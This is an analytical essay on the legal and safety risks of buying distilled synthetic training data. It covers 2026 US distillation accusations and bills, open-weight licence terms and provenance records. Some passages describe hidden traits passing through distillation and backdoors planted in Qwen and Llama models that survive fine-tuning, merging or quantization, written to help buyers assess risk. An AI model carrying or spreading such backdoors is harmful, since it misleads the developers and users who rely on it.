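In the closed-teacher version, the seller broke the provider's terms to write the solutions. Suppose first that the buyer doesn't know this, because the seller claims to have used its own model and nothing about the price or the text suggests otherwise. The buyer has not broken the terms or induced anyone else to. It has no reason to suspect a stolen secret, and ordinary mathematics solutions probably don't contain one. But if the solutions reproduce passages from one registered textbook, the buyer may owe the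 publisher damages, possibly as little as $200.

A buyer may notice phrases typical of a closed model in a dataset and pay for it even though the seller refuses to name the teacher model. If the dataset was already finished, an inducement claim would probably fail, because the purchase did not cause the seller to generate it. A second order would be riskier because it could lead the seller to generate more. Leading providers publish similar bans on using their models' outputs to train competing models, so a buyer that has identified the model can hardly deny knowing that a ban exists. The buyer's suspicions could also satisfy the "reason to know" test in trade secret law. In copyright law, they could rule out the reduced $200 minimum for statutory damages if the publisher can show that they should have alerted the buyer to copied text.

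The third buyer asks for 50,000 solutions written by the rival's model, knowing that the terms forbid it. The provider has a strong case for inducement, since the order names the model and the seller generates the text only because of that order. If the buyer also directed how the seller opened and used its accounts, the provider could argue that the seller was its agent. The buyer's best defence is pre-emption, on which Ross won in part. The provider must also prove its loss, and an injunction against further orders might be easier to obtain than deletion of the finished model.

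### The incentive not to ask

The rules for the claim that best fits a breach of an output-training ban give buyers a reason not to ask where the data came from. A buyer that asks which model generated the data and gets an honest answer must either give up the purchase or buy with knowledge that a provider can later use against it, whereas a buyer that doesn't ask can often take the same data with little risk. The purchasing manager quoted on Huxiu gave a similar reason for using go-betweens.

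The incentive is weaker for other claims. Ignorance does not prevent copyright liability, and a buyer that ignores obvious warnings may be treated as having had reason to know that a trade secret was stolen. Asking for permission does not necessarily hurt a buyer. Third Circuit judges in the Ross case raised Ross's communications with the law firm Dentons about obtaining the materials, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross replied that bad faith is irrelevant to fair use and cited a Supreme Court decision holding that being denied permission does not count against the person who asked.

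There is a case for protecting buyers that could not have found out how the data was obtained, but it does little for a buyer that could have asked the seller which model generated the data. A small developer can't audit every supplier, and the tests for identifying a teacher model are unreliable when the provider hides its model's reasoning. If every buyer had to answer for every breach further up the chain, providers could in effect extend their terms to companies that never accepted them. Asking about the teacher also matters for safety, because a buyer needs to know the teacher's base model to judge the risk of subliminal learning. Under the law on inducement, however, the answer exposes the buyer to liability even if it asked only to check for hidden traits.

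## Government action against unauthorised distillation

A provider that sues over distillation has to identify the customer, prove a loss and find a defendant within a court's reach. In 2026, the US government took up the providers' complaint as a national security issue. By mid-November it had published accusations and guidance, and members of Congress had proposed several laws, but the government appears not to have sanctioned any company for distillation.

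### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate figures for the three Chinese laboratories the company accused in February. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also reports tracing some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matching Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it.

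OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Computer Weekly). Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini model (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) refers more cautiously to "Alibaba-linked operators".

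On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. The advisory is the government's most detailed account of the practice. It names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development.

| Accuser, 2026 | Accused | Alleged scale |
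|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, through 25,000 accounts |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since late 2024 |

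*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) is the source of the Alibaba figures. The article is mainly about a July claim by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to build its own K3. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before publication. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the September advisory the day after its release, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

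The advisory also says that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. The advisory is not fully independent confirmation of the companies' claims, because it repeats some of them, such as Anthropic's February account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

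### Dates that do not fit

Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after R1. Three of those eight came out after the stated period: Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

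The agencies may have used "V3" and "R1" loosely to include later updates, since DeepSeek released several during 2025. That would explain most of the list, though not the three late models. Similarly, MiniMax's M2 came out in October 2025, a few weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, one of its alleged teachers. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence that does not forbid training on its outputs.

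The campaigns may still have happened, but these errors make the advisory a poor source for the lineage of any particular model. A company accused in court on the basis of it could easily cite the errors in its defence.

### What distillation contributed

Independent commentators doubt that anyone outside the companies knows how much distillation helped. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that DeepSeek had far fewer recorded exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's most powerful. DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. Elon Musk testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

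The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much they influenced DeepSeek's models. If each averaged about 2,000 tokens, 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pretrained V3. But developers fine-tune on much smaller datasets. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a fine-tuning stage with about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 good answers would make up almost a fifth of a set that size. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers, which could influence training without adding much text.

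The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at $15 per million tokens, the 300 million tokens would have cost only $4,500. DeepSeek allegedly used other companies' models too, but the agencies' objection makes more sense if the missing cost is what the American companies spent building the teacher models.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, argues that the scale of the campaigns shows distillation is valuable to the laboratories, but concedes that the public record does not show how central it is to any one of them. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that some Chinese laboratories abuse access to American models, but objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it could discredit a technique that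 academics and businesses need.

### The White House memorandum

Kratsios set out the administration's policy on April 23 in NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies. In it, he accuses actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration promises to share information about the campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices. It also says it will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum imposes no penalties.

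Coordination is difficult because companies worry that exchanging information with competitors could violate antitrust law. Just Security's article recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. In Senate testimony the day before the memorandum, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) also favoured sharing threat information and helping companies monitor misuse, since both would help against other threats.

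### H.R. 8283

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. It protects closed models with American owners. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, provided that the querying does at least one of the following:

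- circumvents access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- violates terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

A customer who uses their real name and pays full price can commit an "attack" just by violating a provider's ban on training models on its outputs. The government may infer the purpose of the querying from its volume, timing and similar signs. Training is exempt if it complies with the provider's terms or the provider has authorised it.

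The bill's penalties apply to "entities of concern", all of them foreign. These include anyone based in or controlled from China, Russia or another designated country, and any other foreign person who attempts an extraction attack. A French start-up, but not an American one, could face sanctions under the bill for breaking a provider's ban on training models on its outputs.

The State Department would have 180 days to assess which entities had carried out attacks, and would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those that had conducted or directed one in the past year. A committee of agencies would vote on adding companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns that prompted the bill would not trigger it. The president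 could also freeze the American property of any identified entity and prohibit transactions with it, even for attacks before that assessment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended H.R. 8283 and approved it unanimously on April 22, so some details may have changed. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

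Reports conflict on whether the House passed the bill. An article republished on Huxiu on July 10 says it did. But Sokhansanj, also writing in July, mentions only the committee's approval, and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still calling for the bill's passage on November 15. The Huxiu article probably mistook the committee's vote for one by the full House. Either way, the bill was not law by mid-November.

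Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* supports the bill but objects to making federal sanctions depend on private terms of service, which vary between companies and change often. Under SpaceXSI's ban on all training, for example, a foreign university that repeated the owl experiment with a SpaceXSI model as the teacher could end up on the attackers list. Maldonado would require both account fraud and systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each listing, since much of it would probably come from the accusing companies.

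### Buyers and open-weight models

H.R. 8283 does not make it an offence to buy extracted data. Its definition of an attack requires querying the closed model, which the buyer of a finished dataset has not done. A foreign buyer that commissions the extraction faces more risk, because the attackers list also covers anyone who directs an attack. An American buyer can't be an entity of concern in either case, though it could face a private claim for inducing a breach of contract.

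Sanctions on a seller could also expose the buyer to penalties. Suppose the seller in the closed-teacher version of the invented case is a Chinese company whose property the president has frozen. An American buyer that paid it $400,000 would risk a civil penalty of up to twice that amount, even if it did not know about the sanctions. The emergency powers law behind these sanctions exempts "informational materials", and the buyer could argue that a dataset qualifies. That argument would be weaker for a commissioned dataset, because in other sanctions programmes the Treasury has generally denied the exemption to works that did not yet exist when the parties made the deal.

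A developer who builds on an open-weight model that someone else distilled is not carrying out an extraction attack, since the developer downloads the weights and never queries the closed teacher model. But Just Security's article warns that if the government froze the property of the company that released the model, American firms with products built on it would face "hard questions". One is whether they could keep relying on a licence from a sanctioned company.

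Procurement proposals would affect these firms more directly. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The ban would extend to models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. The department might therefore be unable to use an American model trained largely on solutions written by Alibaba's Qwen, even if the developer bought the solutions from an American seller. Another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

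The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed in October, is much milder. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

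On October 16 China published its own proposed controls, a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need government approval, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. A foreign data seller could therefore still generate text through a Chinese model's API or with publicly released weights.

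### Fair use at home

On September 1, a week before the advisory, the Justice Department filed a *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. It argued that copying protected works to train a model is fair use, and that a contrary ruling would give foreign rivals an advantage. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* says the filing appears to be the government's first direct intervention in such a case. The filing does not bind the court, as Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* explains.

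Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, published by Lawfare, accuses Washington of inconsistency for calling it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing without permission, but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. Copyright law sharpens the contrast, since authors usually own the copyright in their books, while a model's output often has no copyright owner.

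The best reply is that the two cases differ in how the developer got the text. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and does not excuse opening accounts under false names. Sokhansanj, who opposes new property rights in model outputs, also treats fraudulent access as the proper target for enforcement. On this view, the government can defend training on lawfully obtained books and still punish account fraud.

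H.R. 8283 weakens that reply because it also covers foreign customers who break the provider's terms without committing fraud. American developers are accused of breaking websites' terms in much the same way. Maldonado's narrower definition would remove much of the inconsistency, because the sanctions would then apply to deception rather than unlicensed learning.

### Altered answers in resold data

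The advisory recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. According to SecureWorld, providers could shorten the model's reasoning, vary its style or substitute a different but still correct line of reasoning. CyberInsider adds that they could send the requests to a less capable model. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, who could then look for another source, but say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

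If the account holder sells data, the altered answers can reach a buyer the provider never suspected. In the closed-teacher version of the invented case, the provider might flag the seller's account halfway through the 50,000 solutions and switch it to a weaker model. The seller, unaware of the change, would sell the whole set as the leading model's work. The buyer would pay full price for inferior data, and any record naming the teacher would be wrong even though the seller had been honest.

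This could also happen with data that the seller had the right to generate. A seller with the provider's permission still sends large numbers of similar requests, and SecureWorld warns that automated checks may confuse legitimate heavy users with distillers. Zhou reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new detection system below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to accounts, the system could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest accounts. A customer would notice the responses Zhou describes, which are lower usage limits, bans and extra charges. But Anthropic said in February that it was also developing ways to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without affecting legitimate customers.

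The harm to a buyer depends on what the provider changes in the model's output. A correct solution in a different style may do no harm, while shallow reasoning could teach the student model to reason badly. Bo Jiang (2026) tested nine defences that change or restrict a model's output and found that most did little to reduce the quality of student models. Removing the written reasoning did the most damage in mathematics. If the overall result holds more widely, subtle changes would rarely ruin a purchased dataset and would do little to stop distillers.

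Stronger changes to the answers might hurt small buyers more than the laboratories they target. According to the advisory, the accused laboratories already check the answers they collect for signs of tampering. A small buyer that inspects a few percent of a delivery is unlikely to notice changes designed to be hard to detect, and it cannot ask the provider about them because it has no account there.

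## Open-weight licences and the models derived from them

A seller that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs no account with the model's developer, so the developer can't monitor its requests or alter the model's answers. The seller's obligations come from the licence for the weights. Most current licences let people train other models on the output. Some attach conditions, but these are hard to enforce against a buyer that received only the data.

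### Llama and the naming rule

Meta's early licences were stricter than OpenAI's terms. The Llama 2 licence (Meta, 2023) barred licensees from using the model or its output to "improve any other large language model", whether or not that model competed with Meta's. Meta kept the ban for Llama 3 but dropped it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, as the marked-up comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows. Licensees may now train any model on Llama's output, but if they release that model, its name must begin with "Llama".

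Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) keeps the rule that a model trained on Llama's output must have "Llama" at the start of its name. Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product containing it, must supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". A seller can deliver a dataset without doing either, because the dataset does not contain the model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer that uses Llama 3.1 to generate a synthetic dataset and trains its own model on it. The new model needs "Llama" at the start of its name, but not the "Built with Llama" notice.

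In Meta's example, one company generates the data and trains the model. When two companies divide the work, the naming rule can have no effect. The seller releases no model, so it has nothing to name, and the licence does not require it to tell the buyer about the rule. The buyer releases a model but may never have accepted the licence. Companies accept it by clicking a button or by using or distributing the "Llama Materials", which Meta defines as the model and its documentation, not its output. Without accepting the licence, a buyer that wanted to follow the rule would lack permission to use the trademark, because Meta grants that permission only to licensees.

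The buyer's position changes if it has accepted a Llama licence for some other reason. Unlike OpenAI's definition of output, Meta's rule covers "any outputs or results" of the model, no matter who generated them. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this could matter. The Allen Institute for AI avoided using Llama models directly to build its open model OLMo 3 because of their licence. But it trained OLMo 3 on prompts from a public dataset, OpenThoughts3, some of which came from another dataset, Big-Math, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them.

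Hong and colleagues call this a potential licence violation. A violation would be hard to establish if the institute had never accepted Meta's terms, but it had previously released models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1. Meta could therefore argue that the naming rule bound the institute and that OLMo 3's name breaks it. Meta does not appear to have made that argument.

### Gemma and responsible-use licences

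Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* govern the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. Google claims no rights in the output and states that output is not a "Model Derivative", so buying a dataset generated by Gemma places no duty on the buyer. But a model trained on that dataset may be a derivative, because the definition includes any model trained on synthetic data from Gemma to "perform similarly to Gemma". Anyone who distributes such a model must pass on Google's use restrictions and a copy of the terms, even if customers can use the model only through an API. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* define derivatives of its medical models in the same way.

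The buyer in the invented case could dispute that definition, because it bought the 50,000 mathematics solutions to get a model that was good at mathematics, not one that resembled Gemma. Google could reply that a model that solves problems the way Gemma does performs similarly to Gemma.

Google would also have to show that the buyer agreed to the terms. Under the terms, anyone who uses a Model Derivative accepts them, so a buyer could become bound by running its own model. A court would probably not enforce that clause against a buyer that did not know Gemma had generated the data. A buyer that knew the source and had read the terms would have a weaker defence.

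Google counts text written by a Model Derivative as output, so another model trained on that text could also be a Model Derivative. Meta's naming rule probably does not extend that far, because a model that was trained on Llama output but contains no Llama weights does not produce Llama output itself.

Google's definition closely follows that of OpenRAIL-M, a responsible-use licence from the research collaboration BigScience. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that licences of this type let anyone use a model except for listed purposes, such as surveillance or generating misinformation. OpenRAIL-M treats a model trained to imitate the original as a derivative, and anyone who distributes that model must pass on the restrictions. Unlike Google's terms, it also expressly forbids using the output in ways that breach the licence.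 A seller could therefore breach it by supplying a dataset for a purpose the seller knows to be forbidden, but a buyer that received only the data has still not agreed to the licence.

### MIT and Apache 2.0

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and stated that users may distil it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models use Apache 2.0. Both licences require anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices, but neither has terms on the model's output. A dataset is not normally a copy of the model that generated it, so these requirements do not apply to the dataset or to a model trained on it.

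Google and Meta have moved to the Apache 2.0 licence for some newer models. Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that it was releasing Gemma 4 under the licence, and Meta used it in August for Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from its Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The older licences still apply to the older models.

| Licence | Duty attached to a dataset the model wrote | Duty attached to a model trained on it |
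|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3 | None to pass on | Licensees may not train other language models |
| Llama 3.1 to 4 | None to pass on | Name must begin with "Llama" on release |
| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | None | Pass on terms and use restrictions, if the model is made to perform like Gemma |
| OpenRAIL-M | No forbidden uses of the output | Pass on use restrictions, if the model is made to perform like the original |
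| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 4) | None | None |

A developer can sometimes enforce an open licence through copyright, without relying on a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court held that someone who copies open-source code without meeting the licence's conditions can infringe copyright. A model developer could use the same argument against a company that redistributes its weights, although courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights at all. The argument fails against a data buyer, because the buyer copies no weights and the developer usually owns no copyright in the text. The developer must then rely on contract, so each licence in the table binds the buyer only if the buyer accepted it.

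In the open-weight version of the invented case, the buyer did accept a licence, because it built its model on the same base. If that base is Llama 4 or Gemma 3, the buyer's model has to meet the licence's conditions whether or not it was trained on the purchased solutions. The data's origin matters more when the solutions come from a different model family than the buyer's base. A buyer that builds on Qwen3 and buys solutions generated by Gemma 3 may believe that its model is free of conditions, while Google may regard it as a derivative of Gemma 3.

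### Derivative families on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, has a field where uploaders can name the model they started from. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that the field is optional and unverified, and that the site hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 models in February 2026. They searched several fields in each record for a parent model and found one for 750,495 models, or 29 percent. Some of the rest have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but nobody knows how many. The resulting network included about 244,000 fine-tuned models, 270,000 adapters (small add-ons such as those LoRA produces), 125,000 compressed models and 14,000 merged models.

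Most recorded chains of derived models are short. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models and found 191,072 links between a parent and a model fine-tuned from it. Only 40,922 chains had two such links, and 10,965 had three. A few model families reached nearly 40 generations when all kinds of derivation were counted.

These family trees mostly leave out distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for example, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. Under that definition, a model trained from scratch on text generated by Gemma has no parent, even though it may count as a derivative under Google's terms.

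### How licences change down the chain

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of models and the models derived from them in 320,065 pairs, and found that the labels differed in 15 percent, or about 48,000. They could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84 percent of changes were from a higher licence to a lower one, with Gemma, Llama and responsible-use licences near the top and permissive and other open licences further down. A changed label is not always a breach, since Google, for example, lets developers add their own terms to a Gemma derivative if they also pass on Google's.

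A derivative model's card, the page that describes the model, is also about half as long on average as its parent's. Around 30 percent of derivative models have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from datasets to models and then to applications. They collected records of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that loads any of 9,112 popular models. A program compared the licences at each link and reported a conflict when their terms contradicted each other. The answer depended heavily on the rules the program used:

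| Link | Conflicts under the study's rules | Under the EU's compatibility rules | Under an earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

The gap in the second row comes mainly from licences written for AI models, such as Llama's. The study's rules require an application to carry its model's licence terms, and only 0.4 percent of applications using models under these licences kept a licence of that type. But an application that downloads a model from Hugging Face when it runs does not itself distribute the weights, and its author may put the application's own code under MIT. The 35.5 percent figure is therefore better evidence that applications often don't show their models' licences than that a third of these developers broke one.

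The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had a permissive label. It found that 96.5 percent of the datasets and 95.8 percent of the models lacked the full licence text. Even when a dataset had complete documents, only 28 percent of the models trained on it kept its copyright notice, and about 6 percent of applications kept a model's notice. The researchers warn that users may then fall outside the licence and have no permission. A court might instead treat the label as permission, since the owner chose it. For a data buyer, the lost notices matter mostly because a notice naming the original developer is a simple clue to a model's origins.

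### Shared bases and hidden traits

Hidden traits pass most easily between a teacher and a student built on the same base model, so the number of bases in common use affects how often a seller's teacher and a buyer's student share one. Wei and colleagues found that most derivatives are built on a small minority of models. Google says Gemma alone has over 100,000 variants. If data sellers and buyers choose bases the way other developers do, many will choose the same ones. This is an inference, because these studies count published models and do not record which ones sellers use as teachers.

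Wei and colleagues report that 299,490 models, 43.7 percent of their network, belong to a single connected group, but two models in that group may have no base in common. The group includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which do not share weights. A single family tree of that size, with one parent per model, would have 299,489 links. This group has 324,020 because some models, such as merged models, have more than one parent and so join otherwise separate families.

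Models in the same family may not share a base, because developers often release each size as a separate base, as Laufer and colleagues point out. A seller may prefer a large Qwen3 model as the teacher because it writes better solutions, while the buyer fine-tunes a small one because it is cheaper to run. Those models started from different parameters, which made transfer much weaker in Tang and colleagues' experiments. To judge the risk, a buyer needs to know the exact version and size of the teacher's base.

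### Merging, compression and repeated distillation

A derivative can also inherit faults directly, because it contains its parent's weights. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) in Qwen and Llama models, and the backdoors survived fine-tuning. Researchers mostly have to infer what happens to a trait acquired through subliminal learning when someone merges, compresses or distils the model again.

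Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. Suppose two models start from the same base θ, and fine-tuning changes them by d₁ and d₂. An equal average of the two is

θ + ½d₁ + ½d₂

If d₁ includes a hidden trait, the merged model keeps half of that change. The trait's effect on behaviour may be more or less than half as strong, because a model's answers don't vary in proportion to its weights, and d₂ may strengthen or cancel the trait. A buyer would have to test the merged model itself and also check the licences of all its parents, since one that forbids commercial use restricts the whole merge.

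Compression usually means quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that the model needs less memory. Rounding probably doesn't erase a slight trait. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and fine-tuning raised every weight by 0.01, about nine in ten weights would round to the same value as before and one in ten would move up by a full 0.1, so the average change would still be 0.01. Hadley and Gultepe's experiments with random noise also suggest that traits can survive imprecise weights, but this evidence is indirect because rounding is not random noise.

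Repeated distillation is common, but its effect on hidden traits is less certain. Hong and colleagues read the technical reports of 15 model families and recorded 2,778 dependencies by hand, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. OLMo 3, for example, trained partly on text from OLMo 2. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements written by Claude 3 because it had accidentally trained on the older model's text from the web. Errors can therefore pass from one generation to the next, but these errors were visible in the text.

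The experiments on subliminal learning mostly stop at one generation of students. If each generation acquired 40 percent of its teacher's trait, the third would have 6.4 percent of the original. The trait might fade more slowly if developers started each generation from the same base model, or disappear at once if they switched to a different one. A related trait could also replace the original, as in Zhao and Zhong's experiments with colours.

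### Permissive reuse and traceability

Permissive licences let small companies and universities adapt models that they could not afford to train. They also make safety research easier, because much of the work on subliminal learning uses open-weight models and tests such as SALVE need access to the weights. A seller whose teacher model has an MIT or Apache licence can name the model without admitting a breach, unlike a seller that ignored a closed model's terms.

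The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences do not require someone who sells a dataset of a model's output to name the model, so buyers may be unable to tell which model produced the data. Meta's naming rule was an attempt to keep the source model identifiable after distillation, and Muse Glimmer's licence has no such rule.

It isn't clear that much was lost, because developers often disregard stricter terms. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model on R1's output and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, labelled as MIT-licensed. Unless Meta agreed to an exception, the name should have begun with "Llama". In this case the model's origins are still easy to see, because DeepSeek chose to include both source models in the name.

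## Records of where data and models came from

Few datasets have names that show their origins as clearly as the name of DeepSeek's model does, so data buyers have to rely on provenance records. A provenance record is a document or signed file that states where a dataset or model came from and what changes people made to it. Existing formats allow for most of the information a buyer of synthetic data needs, but require very little of it.

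### What a useful record contains

A record should identify the teacher model by its exact version. "Qwen3" is too vague, because the name covers models of several sizes that don't share a base. A seller that has the weights can give their hash, a short string, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. A seller that uses a closed model can give only the dates of its requests and the name and version the provider displays.

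The record should also name the teacher model's base model, describe any fine-tuning and reproduce the instructions the seller gave the teacher. It should state where the prompts came from, since they may carry their own licence conditions. The Llama-rewritten prompts used for OLMo 3, for example, may have carried such conditions.

The record should give the filtering rule and the number of answers it removed, not just an entry such as "filtered for quality". Long and Paulo found that the choice of what to discard can itself introduce a trait.

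Dates help establish which version of a provider's terms applied. The teacher model, the prompts and the finished dataset may each have a different licence, so the record should list all three licences. For any tests, the record should state which traits the seller looked for, which student model the seller trained and how long the training lasted. Zhao and Zhong found that similar traits tend to strengthen together early in training and separate later, so a short trial may not show which trait will dominate after a full run.

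The teacher's base model and instructions are the most useful entries in the record for judging the risk of hidden traits. Traits pass much more readily when the teacher and student share a base model, so a buyer that knows the teacher's base model can decide whether to test more heavily or train a different one.

The record should include the instructions given to the teacher model, because a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats", an example from Nief and colleagues, can create a trait without changing the teacher's weights. Two datasets could have the same entries for model, version, licence and date, even though only one would make a student model favour cats. A buyer could see the difference in seconds by reading the instructions, but would otherwise need a method such as SALVE to reconstruct the prompt from the data. The record also needs to cover fine-tuning, because a trait acquired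 that way does not appear in the prompt.

### What the existing formats can hold

The oldest formats are documents for people to read. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a list of questions for dataset creators in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), and Mitchell, Wu and colleagues a similar summary for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A datasheet can hold every fact above, but a less careful seller could answer the question about data collection with only "generated by AI".

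Hugging Face's model and dataset cards include machine-readable fields. For models, `base_model` identifies the parent model and `base_model_relation` records how the new model was derived from it, such as by fine-tuning or merging. For datasets, `language_creators` can have the value `machine-generated`, but there is no standard field for the model that generated the text.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, designed its standards for data that businesses exchange. Its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposed eight elements, including source, legal rights, generation date, generation method and lineage, along with a unique identifier for each record. The Alliance has since released version 1.0.0, as Garrepy reports in *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards*, and taken the standards to OASIS, a standards body. A seller could name the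 teacher model under "generation method", but a general description would also satisfy that element.

The engineering consortium MLCommons publishes Croissant, a machine-readable format for datasets. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every record to include basic facts such as `name`, `creator`, `license` and `datePublished`. Version 1.1 also recommends fields for provenance, and one example uses `prov:wasAttributedTo` to credit a set of labels to "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2". A seller can attach these fields to the whole dataset or to a single value. Attaching them to single values would suit a dataset generated by several teacher models, because the seller could record which teacher produced each answer.

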